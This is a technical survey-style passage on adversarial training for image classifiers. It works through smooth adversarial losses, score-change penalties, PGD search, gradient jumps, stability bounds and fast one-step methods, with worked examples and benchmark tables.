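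Mao and colleagues used $\tau = 0.4$ in their main robustness experiments, with $\nu$ and $\rho$ both 1 by default. This $\nu$ is too small for their training loss to be an upper bound on the worst-case value of its own clean term. With ten classes, the training loss can also fall below the worst-case loss built from $\Phi_\rho$. For example, if an alteration lowers all nine score differences from 0.3 to 0, the worst-case loss is 4.97, but the clean term (3.99) and the penalty (0.90) add up to only 4.89. The shortfall is small, but the consistency proof requires the inequality to hold everywhere. Mao and colleagues found similar results with $\tau = 1$, for which $\nu = 1$ is large enough.

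### How the scores respond to the input

If the score-difference vector is $L$-Lipschitz in the perturbation ball, the penalty is at most $\gamma L$, because every input in the ball is within $\gamma$ of $x$. No score difference can fall by more than the penalty, so the classifier is robust at $x$ if the penalty is smaller than the clean margin. In the three-class example, the penalty and the clean margin are both 1.5, so this test narrowly fails, although the altered image still has a margin of 0.3.

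For a small ball, derivatives at $x$ give a good approximation. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the score differences, with one row for each rival class and one column for each input coordinate. A small change $\delta$ moves the score-difference vector by about $J\delta$, so as $\gamma$ shrinks,

$$\sup_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} \|\Delta_h(x+\delta,y) - \Delta_h(x,y)\|_2 \;\approx\; \gamma \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \|J\delta\|_2 .$$

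The maximum on the right is an operator norm of $J$, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. If the ball uses the Euclidean norm, this operator norm is the largest singular value of $J$, which standard software computes quickly. If the ball uses the maximum norm, the best $\delta$ lies at a corner of a cube, where every coordinate is +1 or −1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cube has $2^{3072}$ corners, and no efficient exact method is known for the general problem.

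The approximation can fail badly when the ball is not small. If a score difference equals $x^2$ near $x = 0$, its derivative there is 0, but it still changes by $\gamma^2$ within the ball. A network can also have scores that are flat at a training image and steep just beside it. The supremum includes such changes, but a penalty on the Jacobian at the image alone would miss them.

For linear models the approximation is exact at any radius. Let class $k$ have the score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, and let $V_y$ be the matrix with a row $w_y - w_{y'}$ for each rival $y'$. Under Euclidean perturbations the penalty is

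$$\gamma\,\sigma_{\max}(V_y),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. As an example, take two inputs and three classes with weights $w_{\text{cat}} = (1,0)$, $w_{\text{dog}} = (0,1)$ and $w_{\text{frog}} = (0,0)$. For a cat, the rows of $V_y$ are (1, −1) and (1, 0), and the largest singular value is 1.618. The value is the same for a dog, but only 1 for a frog. With $\gamma = 0.5$, every cat and dog has a penalty of 0.81 and every frog 0.5, wherever the picture lies in input space. A linear model's score-change penalty is thus a penalty on its weights, with a separate value for each class.

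With two classes and a single score $w \cdot x$, the formula reduces to $\gamma\|w\|_2$. Under the maximum norm it becomes $\gamma\|w\|_1$, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.02, an attacker could shrink the gap by 1.93 under the maximum norm, compared with 0.55 for a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5.

The penalty is the same for every linear classifier whose weight vector has a given fixed length. Awasthi and colleagues used linear classifiers with $\|w\|_2 = 1$ to compare their loss with TRADES. With $\nu = 1/\rho$, their loss is then $\Phi_\rho(y\,w \cdot x) + \gamma/\rho$. The second term is constant and cannot affect which $w$ is best, so any robustness of the best classifier in those examples must come from the clean term, through the choice of $\rho$.

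### Corners in the training objective

Gradient descent changes the weights, so training depends on the slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with one input $x = 1$, one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. This is cross-entropy for two classes with a score difference of $-\theta x$, so a lower $\theta$ gives a lower loss on the clean input.

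If an attacker can move $x$ by up to $\gamma$ from 1, the worst input is $1 + \gamma$ for positive $\theta$ and $1 - \gamma$ for negative $\theta$. The worst-case loss is $\log(1 + e^{\theta + \gamma|\theta|})$. As $\theta$ increases through 0, the worst input switches from $1 - \gamma$ to $1 + \gamma$, and the loss is not differentiable there because its slope jumps from $(1-\gamma)/2$ to $(1+\gamma)/2$.

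The score-change penalty for the same model is $\gamma|\theta|$. The table compares the slopes just to the left and right of $\theta = 0$ at the two radii that Liu and colleagues plotted, with $\nu = 1$.

| Loss | Left and right slopes, $\gamma = 0.6$ | Left and right slopes, $\gamma = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Worst-case cross-entropy | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.1, 1.1 |
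| Clean plus unsquared penalty | −0.1, 1.1 | −0.7, 1.7 |
| Clean plus squared penalty | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The smooth adversarial loss with the unsquared penalty has a corner twice as sharp as that of the worst-case loss. Its slope is negative to the left of the corner and positive to the right, so its minimum is at $\theta = 0$ and the best model's output does not depend on its input. Liu and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the worst-case loss also has its minimum at zero whenever the radius is large enough. In the example, the unsquared penalty already puts the minimum there at the smaller radius.

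Squaring removes the corner in this example because the corner comes from the norm, which is not differentiable where the score change is zero. Other corners come from the supremum, and squaring does not remove those. Squaring also changes which classifier is optimal for a given $\nu$.

Danskin's theorem describes the corners of a supremum. Let $f(\theta, x')$ be continuous, with a continuous gradient in $\theta$, and let $F(\theta)$ be its maximum over all $x'$ in a closed, bounded set. If a single input $x^*$ attains the maximum, $F$ is differentiable and

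$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x^*).$$

This is why adversarial training can treat the worst input as fixed. If several inputs tie for the maximum, the slope of $F$ in a direction $d$ is the largest value of $d \cdot \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x^*)$ over the tied inputs $x^*$. $F$ then has a corner unless they all give the same gradient.

Ties without corners are common. In a linear model, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ always change the scores by the same distance, and they give the same gradient for the squared penalty. A tie does produce a corner when the score difference is $\theta x + x^2$, the clean input is 0 and $\gamma = 1$. The largest change is the greater of $|1 + \theta|$ at $x = 1$ and $|1 - \theta|$ at $x = -1$, so the penalty is $1 + |\theta|$. Its square is $1 + 2|\theta| + \theta^2$, whose slope still jumps from −2 to 2 at $\theta = 0$.

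Corners alone do not make an objective hard to minimise, especially if it is convex. The score-change penalty is convex in the scores, because the change is linear in them and both the norm and the supremum preserve convexity. The smooth adversarial loss is therefore convex in the scores whenever its clean term is. The clean term is convex for cross-entropy and every other comp-sum loss with $\tau \le 1$, but not for those with $\tau > 1$, which are bounded. In a linear model, the scores are linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the scores is also convex in the weights.

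This link does not hold for a neural network because its scores are not linear in its weights. It fails even for a network with one weight in each of two layers and the score difference $\theta_1\theta_2 x$. The penalty $\gamma|\theta_1\theta_2|$ is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but $0.25\gamma$ halfway between them. It is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

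### How far the gradient can jump

Liu and colleagues bounded the size of these jumps for the supremum-based loss. They assumed that the ordinary loss is Lipschitz in the weights, that its weight gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the weights move, and that the same gradient changes at a rate of at most $K$ as the input moves. The worst-case loss $F$ is then still Lipschitz in the weights, with the same constant, but its gradient satisfies only

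$$\|\nabla F(\theta_1) - \nabla F(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\gamma K.$$

The last term does not shrink as $\theta_1$ approaches $\theta_2$, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can switch the worst input between points up to $2\gamma$ apart. In the one-weight example, the gradient at $\theta = 0$ is $x/2$, which changes with the input at a rate of 1/2, so the jump is $2\gamma \times 1/2 = \gamma$.

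Liu and colleagues also studied how this affects stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few training examples. For smooth losses, standard results guarantee that the gradient shrinks towards zero under suitable conditions. For the worst-case loss, they proved only that, after enough steps, the probability of a gradient longer than $4\gamma K$ is below 1/3 and the probability of one longer than $10\gamma K$ is below 5%. These upper limits do not prove that large gradients persist in every problem, but in the group's experiments with networks, larger radii left large gradients at the end of training and led to sharper minima.

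*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) extended this analysis to attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. (This is Xuyang Zhong, not the author of the dissertation on consistency.) Its bound on the jump grows with the distance between the two worst perturbations, which can be much larger for sparse attacks. The bound also contains a constant that remains when the two perturbations are the same, so it is positive even for ordinary training, where the loss has no jumps under the paper's assumptions. Only the part that depends on the distance therefore supports the paper's argument.

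Experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest that adding a clean loss can help. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it against attacks on 20 pixels. When they cut the search during training from 20 steps to one, accuracy under attack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with adversarial training, but only from 61.7% to 31.0% with a version of TRADES. They attribute part of the failure to the rough loss surface and smooth it with soft labels (targets that give every class some probability) and a weighted sum of clean and adversarial losses. A clean loss has no inner maximum, so it adds no corners of this kind, but TRADES differs from adversarial training in other ways too. The attacks were also of a type that smooth adversarial losses do not target.

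The gradient of the score-change penalty can also jump. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the weight derivatives of the score-difference vector by at most $Md$. The penalty measures how much this vector changes between $x$ and $x'$, so its gradient has length at most $M\gamma$, and two such gradients differ by at most $2M\gamma$. With the factor $\nu$, the jump is at most $2\nu M\gamma$, which is proportional to the radius $\gamma$, like the bound for the worst-case loss.

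Squaring the penalty multiplies its gradient by twice the score change. If $S$ is the largest score change, the limit on jumps in the gradient becomes $4\nu M\gamma S$. Since $S$ is at most $\gamma L$, this limit shrinks with the square of the radius, and training that reduces the score changes also reduces the possible jumps. The word "smooth" therefore fits the squared penalty used in the PSAL experiments better than the formula in the theory, although the squared penalty still has corners.

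### Stability and robust overfitting

Non-smoothness may also affect how well a robust network performs on new data. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall partway through while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, which is called robust overfitting. Several researchers have studied it through uniform stability, a bound on how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's expected loss on any input. If this bound is $\varepsilon$, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most $\varepsilon$.

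For a smooth, convex loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ in the weights, Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that SGD with $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ has a generalisation gap of at most $2L^2T\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. This bound shrinks as $N$ grows, but for non-smooth losses it has an additional term that does not depend on $N$. Xing and colleagues applied a bound of this kind to adversarial training in 2021. Xiao, Fan and colleagues pointed out in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) that this bound is the same for every perturbation radius, so it stays large even as the radius goes to zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training.

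Xiao and colleagues used the limit on gradient jumps instead. They call a function $\eta$-approximately smooth if its gradient satisfies the Lipschitz condition up to an added constant $\eta$. The worst-case loss has $\eta = 2\gamma K$, and in the convex case the gap is at most

$$L\Big(\eta + \frac{2L}{N}\Big)T\alpha.$$

When $\gamma = 0$, this is the 2016 result. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $2L/N$ is only $0.00004L$, and even a small $\eta$ can dominate. The contribution of $\eta$ grows with every training step, and more data does not reduce it. Xiao and colleagues also constructed functions on which $\eta$ makes the trained weights move apart, though in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T$. Their bound for non-convex losses has a similar $\eta$ term.

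The theory matches some of what happens in practice. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a fixed learning rate with radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The bound is also smaller when training stops early, and averaging the weights over training halves it. But the bound depends on worst-case constants that nobody knows for real networks, and a growing upper bound does not prove that the gap itself grows for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer the theory as a possible explanation.

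The convex bound also applies to smooth adversarial losses if the clean loss is smooth and the assumptions on the scores hold. The unsquared penalty has $\eta = 2\nu M\gamma$, so the extra term again grows in proportion to the radius. The squared penalty has $\eta = 4\nu M\gamma S$. These formulas do not show that either loss overfits less than adversarial training, because the constants $K$, $M$ and $S$ measure different things and depend on the network.

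Changing the optimiser can remove the extra term altogether. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, introduced a second set of weights $u$ and minimised

$$F(\theta) + \frac{p}{2}\|\theta - u\|^2$$

over both sets. The lowest values are those of the original problem, since $u$ can simply equal $\theta$. For a fixed $u$ and a large enough $p$, the problem in $\theta$ is strongly convex, which makes its solution insensitive to any single training example. This works for networks because the worst-case loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. The remaining problem in $u$ is smooth. The method alternates between a few ordinary training steps on $\theta$ and a step that moves $u$ towards $\theta$.

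The resulting stability bound has no term that depends on the radius alone, and the method reduced robust overfitting in experiments. Xiao and colleagues note that weight averaging plays a similar role. The PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM experiments both used weight averaging and early stopping, so their accuracy does not show how the losses would behave without them.

### Two methods called smooth adversarial training

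The name "smooth adversarial training" refers to two other methods, neither of which uses a score-change penalty. Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed the first in 2020. It keeps the supremum-based loss but replaces ReLU, which has a corner at zero, with a smooth activation function such as SiLU. This gives better gradients for finding the worst input and for updating the weights. The PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM experiments also used SiLU, so their networks were smooth functions of the weights even though the training objective could have corners.

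Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues used the same name that year for a curriculum meant to smooth the loss surface by starting with easy adversarial examples and gradually making them harder. Liu and colleagues propose a similar remedy, raising the perturbation radius from a low value and then varying it in cycles. The limit on gradient jumps is proportional to the radius, so the objective has smaller jumps early in training, but the corners return as the radius grows.

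## Finding the worst-case score change and training on it

PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM estimate the largest score change in the perturbation ball with ten steps of PGD, the search that adversarial training also uses. Under the maximum norm and with PSAL's squared penalty, training on one batch goes as follows:

1. Pass the clean images through the network and compute the score-difference vector $\Delta_h(x,y)$ of each.
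2. For each image, pick a random starting point $x^0$ in its perturbation ball.
3. Pass the current point $x^t$ through the network. Compute the gradient of $\|\Delta_h(x^t,y) - \Delta_h(x,y)\|_2^2$ with respect to $x^t$, holding the weights and the clean score differences fixed.
4. Move every colour value by $\alpha$ up or down, following the sign of the gradient, and project the result back into the ball. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has made ten moves.
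5. Compute the combined loss $\ell(h,x,y) + \nu\,\|\Delta_h(x^{10},y) - \Delta_h(x,y)\|_2^2$ and average it over the batch.
6. Update the weights by gradient descent on this average, treating $x^{10}$ as fixed. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also shrinks them slightly at each update.

The search maximises the size of the score change, so the network may well still classify the resulting input correctly. Suppose an image has clean score differences of (1.5, 2.0). One perturbation in the ball changes them to (−0.1, 1.4), which is a misclassification, and another changes them to (3.2, 3.5), which is a more confident correct answer. The score changes have Euclidean lengths of 1.71 and 2.27, so a perfect search returns the second perturbation. The training update then targets a harmless change, and reduces the harmful one only if both depend on the same weights. The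 penalty is still an upper bound on the harmful change, since 2.27 exceeds 1.71.

### Why the search starts at a random point

If $J(x')$ is the Jacobian of the score differences at $x'$, the gradient of the squared distance is

$$2\,J(x')^\top \big(\Delta_h(x',y) - \Delta_h(x,y)\big).$$

At the clean input the difference in scores is zero, so the gradient of the squared distance is also zero and a search started there would never move. The unsquared distance has no gradient there, because the norm has a corner at zero. Everywhere else the two gradients point in the same direction, so squaring doesn't change the signs the search follows. Adversarial training can start at the clean image because cross-entropy usually has a non-zero gradient there, but TRADES can't because the divergence it maximises is at its minimum.

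The starting point also affects where the search ends. Close to the clean image, the gradient at a perturbation $\delta$ is about $2J^\top J\delta$. In a Euclidean ball, repeated steps along this gradient resemble power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's largest singular value, so almost every start leads to the same answer.

Under the maximum norm, PGD can stop at the wrong corner of the ball even for a linear model. For example, a model may have two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and score differences that change as $2a - b$ and $2b$. With a radius of 0.1, raising both inputs by 0.1 changes the differences by 0.1 and 0.2, a distance of 0.224. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by 0.1 changes them by 0.3 and −0.2, a distance of 0.361, which is the maximum. PGD can still stop at the first corner because moving either input back a little reduces the distance, making that corner a local maximum.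 From a uniformly random start, the search ends at this corner or the opposite one 27.5% of the time. Running it from five starts and keeping the best result would cut the failure rate to 0.16%, but would take five times the computation.

### Replacing the norm by its square

Awasthi and colleagues square the norm in their experiments. They argue that the squared and unsquared problems are equivalent when $\Phi$ is a convex function of $h$, and that the squared one is more efficient to solve. To show the equivalence, one can rewrite the penalty as a constraint. Let $A$ be the average clean loss plus weight decay, and $B$ the average score-change penalty. A model that minimises $A + \nu B$ also minimises $A$ among all models with $B \le c$, where $c$ is that model's value of $B$. The constraint $B \le c$ is the same as $B^2 \le c^2$, and in a convex problem one can usually turn the squared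 constraint back into a penalty, $\nu' B^2$.

This does not justify the substitution in the experiments, with the old value of $\nu$ unchanged. The new multiplier is $\nu' = \nu/(2c)$, so keeping $\nu$ generally gives a different solution. For example, if $c = 0.1$, $\nu'$ has to be five times $\nu$.

If $c = 0$, there may be no suitable $\nu'$. In the earlier one-weight model with clean loss $\log(1 + e^\theta)$ and penalty $0.6|\theta|$, the best weight is $\theta = 0$. With the squared penalty, the best weight is negative for every finite $\nu'$ (−0.52 when $\nu' = 1$), because at zero the squared penalty is flat and the clean loss has slope 0.5. This model is convex, so convexity alone does not make the two problems equivalent.

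The experiments also used the average of the squared per-image penalties, whereas the argument uses the square of the average. Score changes of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two changes of 0.5, but the average of their squares is 0.41 rather than 0.25. Squaring before averaging therefore emphasises the images whose scores change most. Finally, the step from the constraint back to the penalty relies on the loss being convex in the weights, which a neural network's loss is not.

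Squaring the score change also weakens the upper bound for sum losses, as it does for cross-entropy. For ten classes and $\rho = 1$, the derivation requires a penalty of at least $3z$ for a score change of $z$. PSAL's penalty on CIFAR-10 is $z^2$, which is that large only when $z$ is at least 3. On CIFAR-100, with $\rho = 0.3$ and $\nu = 6$, the penalty is large enough only when the score change is at least 5.5.

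The full loss can then fall below the worst-case loss it should bound. Suppose an alteration lowers all nine score differences from 0.3 to 0, a score change of 0.9. The worst-case sum of $\rho$-margin losses is 9. PSAL's clean term for CIFAR-10, the $\rho$-logistic loss, adds up to 7.20 and the squared penalty is 0.81, so the total is only 8.01. With the unsquared penalty and $\nu = 3$, the total would have been 9.90, which is above 9.

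Raising $\nu$ reduces the shortfall without removing it, because $\nu z^2$ is smaller than $3z$ for all small enough $z$. The general relation is

$$3z \le \nu z^2 + \frac{9}{4\nu},$$

so the squared penalty can be too small by up to 2.25 when $\nu = 1$ and by up to 0.25 when $\nu = 9$.

### Lower and upper estimates of the supremum

PGD estimates the supremum by the score change at a point in the ball, so its estimate cannot be too high. The computed loss can therefore be lower than the true smooth adversarial loss, but not higher. The consistency theorems bound a model's excess robust error by an expression that contains the true loss. This bound may not hold if the PGD estimate replaces the true loss.

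The linear model with two inputs shows how a low estimate can mislead. Suppose the clean score differences are (0.25, 1.0), so the margin is 0.25. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 and raising $b$ by 0.1 reduces the first difference by 0.3, to −0.05, and the model misclassifies the input. A search that stops at the wrong corner finds a score change of only 0.224. Because this is below the margin, treating it as the supremum would lead to the false conclusion that the classifier is robust at this input.

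A valid guarantee needs an upper estimate of the score change. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers can provide one, since the constant of the whole network is at most their product. For a linear layer and Euclidean distances, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. In the two-input model this is 2.56, and the longest alteration in the ball has Euclidean length 0.141, so the score change is at most 0.362, very close to the true value of 0.361. For deep networks the product is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, although there may be no alteration that every layer stretches by its full factor.

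Interval bounds instead track the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. If $a$ and $b$ can each move by 0.1, then $2a - b$ can move by at most 0.3 and $2b$ by at most 0.2, which gives 0.361 exactly. With more layers, the intervals become too wide because they are computed without accounting for how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose one layer computes $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$, and the next computes $u - v$. This output equals $2b$, so it can move by only 0.2, but the interval bound is 0.4 because $u$ and $v$ can each move by 0.2 and are treated as independent.

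A loss built on either kind of upper estimate is never below the true smooth adversarial loss. But a loose estimate penalises score changes that no perturbation in the ball can cause. Training on it can push the network towards scores that hardly respond to the input and reduce clean accuracy.

### Cost

Ordinary training runs each image through the network once forward and once backward. The ten PGD steps add ten passes in each direction, and the combined loss uses both the clean and the altered image, for a total of about twelve passes each way. This compares with eleven for adversarial training, whose final loss uses only the altered image. By this count, the 800 epochs (full runs through the training set) that Awasthi and colleagues used for PSAL took about as much computation as 9,600 epochs of ordinary training.

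TRADES with ten steps also needs about twelve passes. The two methods differ only in how they compare the clean and altered outputs, which takes little time compared with running the network. Mao and colleagues report that an epoch of ADV-COMP-SUM takes about as long as one of TRADES.

### One-step and random estimates

Most of the computation goes into the search, so taking fewer steps is the obvious way to reduce it. If a network is nearly linear within the ball, one step can be enough. In the earlier example, where the score gap is a weighted sum of 3,072 colour values, the gradient of the squared change has either one pattern of signs or its exact opposite throughout the ball. A single step long enough to cross the ball therefore finds the maximum change of 1.93 from almost any starting point. Moving each value up or down by 8/255 at random instead typically changes the gap by only about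 0.035, because most of the effects cancel out.

But training can make the network less linear, and one-step searches then fail. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to nearly 0% while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, link this to using a fixed step size. When they tested a network trained at 8/255 against one-step attacks of many sizes, its accuracy was high for some sizes and dropped sharply for others. Training had reduced the loss near the points that the training attack reached, but not across the whole ball. Training on a one-step estimate of the score change could fail in the same way.

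Random starts help by varying the points that the attack reaches, but they are not always enough. The SORA method also adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss, which it estimates from gradients that training already computes. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, a one-step method that relies on larger random noise. Teymourian and colleagues used attacks on cross-entropy in these experiments, so the results do not directly measure how well SORA works for a penalty on scores.

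Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, developed a penalty for one-step training called NuAT, with a two-step variant, NuAT2. They considered ten-step attacks too expensive for large datasets. NuAT collects the changes in the network's predictions into a matrix $D$, with one row for each image in the batch, and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values $\sigma_k$. Sriramanan and colleagues prove that this is never smaller than the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

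$$\|D\|_* = \sum_k \sigma_k \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} = \|D\|_F .$$

PSAL's squared penalty, summed over a batch, is a squared Frobenius norm of this kind, with score differences in place of predictions. This penalty treats each image separately, whereas the nuclear norm also depends on the relative directions of the images' changes. If the predictions for two images change by distances of 0.3 and 0.4, the Frobenius norm is always 0.5, but the nuclear norm is 0.5 if the changes point in the same direction and 0.7 if they are at right angles.

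*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared fast methods on CIFAR-10, using the same 18-layer network and 100 epochs of training for each. The methods include NuAT and GAT, an earlier one-step method with a Euclidean penalty.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
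| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 2,876 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |

The fast methods also used weight averaging, so the second row is the fairer baseline. NuAT came within 0.4 points of that baseline's robust accuracy in 42% of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. GAT had lower robust accuracy than NuAT but higher clean accuracy.

*Make Some Noise* (2022), which introduced N-FGSM, found that the NuAT and GAT penalties did not prevent catastrophic overfitting at larger radii when used with their default attacks. NuAT's clean accuracy fell to 71.1% at a radius of 10/255 and then rose to 80.1% at 16/255, although a larger radius should make the task harder. Adding the same penalties to N-FGSM prevented the overfitting, and NuAT's clean accuracy at 16/255 was then 52.8%.

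Another way to reduce computation is to use the penalty only in the weight update. The search then maximises the classification loss alone, and training evaluates the penalty at the input the search finds. For the score-change penalty, this would still give a lower bound on the supremum, though probably a looser one. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that using a penalty only in the weight update took less time than using it in both places, and gave better robustness under PGD and comparable robustness under AutoAttack.

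Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, updated robust networks as new types of attack appeared. They kept the adversarial training loss, with its ten-step search, and added the unsquared Euclidean distance between the raw scores for clean and altered inputs, which they estimated with a single step. In ten-epoch updates of existing networks, the penalty increased training time by between 26% and 53%. Training from scratch took 17.17 hours with the penalty and 8.68 without it, but they scaled these times to the epoch with the best result, so part of the gap may come from the runs peaking at different epochs.

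They also tried replacing the search for the penalty's perturbation with random noise, which needs no gradient with respect to the input. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for networks trained against maximum-norm attacks at 8/255 and tested with two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.53% | 50.98% |
| One-step search | 83.18% | 51.47% |
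| Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% |
| Uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% |

The one-step penalty slightly raised robust accuracy against the attack used in training, while both kinds of noise lowered it. The noise was also much larger than the attack. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with the standard deviation used, 0.2, typically has a Euclidean length of about 11, while the longest perturbation in the maximum-norm ball has a length of 1.74. At such distances, the noise penalty is neither a lower nor an upper estimate of the largest score change in the ball.

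## Comparison with adversarial training: score size, margins and clean accuracy

The score-change penalty counts some harmless changes, so the smooth adversarial loss and adversarial training can favour different models even if each finds its exact worst-case perturbation in the ball.

### Score changes that do no harm

The table shows four alterations of an image in a three-class problem. Each moves the score-difference vector by a Euclidean distance of 2.83, so the score-change penalty is the same for all four.

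| Effect of the alteration | Score differences | Change in cross-entropy | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the correct margin | (2, 3) to (4, 5) | −0.145 | None |
| Lowers a very large margin | (10, 12) to (8, 10) | +0.0003 | 2 |
| Reorders the wrong classes | (3, 5) to (5, 3) | 0 | None |
| Causes a misclassification | (1, 3) to (−1, 1) | +1.06 | 2 |

Adversarial training responds strongly only to the last alteration. It uses the highest loss in the ball, which contains the clean image, so an alteration that lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged has no effect on training. The max-loss version of the penalty, which counts only falls in the margin, would also give no penalty to the first and third alterations, but it would penalise the second as heavily as the fourth.

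Penalising harmless changes may help, because a network that learns to keep its scores steady around confidently classified training images may also keep them steady around test images with smaller margins. But the penalty also uses some of the network's capacity to prevent changes that would never have caused an error.

Robey and colleagues search separately for each rival class, maximising its score minus the true class's score, and keep the input with the largest difference. A positive difference means that input is misclassified, and if a perfect search finds none, no input in the ball is misclassified. They then train the model to minimise cross-entropy at the input found. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image.

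### One margin, one weight norm

A linear model shows how the two objectives treat the size of the scores. The example is an illustration and leaves out much of what a neural network can do. There are two classes, and perturbations have Euclidean length of at most $\gamma$. The classifier's direction is fixed, and every point has the same margin $m$ when the weight vector has length 1. Only the weight norm $s$ varies, so the clean margin is $sm$ and an attacker can reduce it by $s\gamma$. With cross-entropy, the two objectives are

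$$\text{adversarial training: } \log\big(1 + e^{-s(m-\gamma)}\big), \qquad \text{penalised: } \log\big(1 + e^{-sm}\big) + \nu\gamma s .$$

If $m$ is greater than $\gamma$, the data are robustly separable, meaning that the classifier labels every point in every ball correctly. The adversarial loss then keeps falling as $s$ grows and has no minimum. The penalised loss does have one. Setting its derivative to zero gives

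$$\frac{m}{1 + e^{sm}} = \nu\gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{1}{m}\log\Big(\frac{m}{\nu\gamma} - 1\Big) \quad \text{if } m > 2\nu\gamma,$$

and $s = 0$ otherwise. At a positive optimum, the model gives the wrong class a probability of exactly $\nu\gamma/m$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\nu = 1$ and $m = 0.3$, the weight norm is 2.31 and the true class gets a probability of two thirds. With $m = 0.15$, the best weight norm is zero. The model gives both classes a probability of one half on every input, although the data are robustly separable.

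The difference comes from how much each method adds to the slope of the loss in $s$. In adversarial training, the perturbation adds $\gamma q$, where $q$ is the probability of the wrong class at the altered input. The penalty adds $\nu\gamma$ whatever the model predicts. At $s = 0$, $q$ is one half, so a penalty with $\nu = 1$ adds twice as much as the perturbation and therefore needs a margin of $2\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. For $m = 0.3$, $q$ falls to 0.39 at a weight norm of 2.31 and to 0.02 at a norm of 20.

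*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes the same comparison for maximum-norm perturbations. Adversarial training puts the term $\gamma\|w\|_1$ inside the logistic loss, where its effect fades as predictions become confident, whereas a weight penalty outside the loss "fails to deactivate in the case of good margin". *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss and weight decay as rescaling the loss.

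The squared penalty is $\nu(\gamma s)^2$, which for this model is ordinary weight decay with coefficient $\nu\gamma^2$. The next table gives the best weight norm for each objective, again with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\nu = 1$. The probability of the true class at the clean input is in brackets.

| Margin $m$ | Adversarial training | Unsquared penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) | 1.21 (0.52) |
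| 0.15 | No limit | 0 (0.50) | 2.94 (0.61) |
| 0.3 | No limit | 2.31 (0.67) | 3.71 (0.75) |
| 1 | No limit | 2.20 (0.90) | 2.82 (0.94) |

As in the earlier one-weight model, the squared penalty never reduces the weights to zero, even at $m = 0.05$, where no positive weight norm makes the model robust. The model therefore still classifies the clean inputs correctly at this margin, whereas adversarial training reduces the weights to zero. This may help explain why Awasthi and colleagues report larger gains in clean accuracy than in accuracy under AutoAttack, though their networks are far from linear.

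### Choosing $\nu$

In the linear example with the unsquared penalty, avoiding collapse for every robustly separable margin requires $\nu \le 1/2$, but the penalised loss is an upper bound on worst-case cross-entropy only if $\nu \ge 1$. Dividing the clean scores by $\rho$ does not resolve this conflict, because the conditions become $\nu\rho \le 1/2$ and $\nu\rho \ge 1$.

Squaring prevents the collapse but weakens the bound. It also means that $\nu$ and $\rho$ combine as $\nu\rho^2$. By this measure, PSAL's CIFAR-100 setting ($\nu = 6$, $\rho = 0.3$) gives 0.54 and its CIFAR-10 setting gives 1, so the larger $\nu$ on CIFAR-100 does not mean a stronger penalty. The comparison is rough because the two settings use different clean losses.

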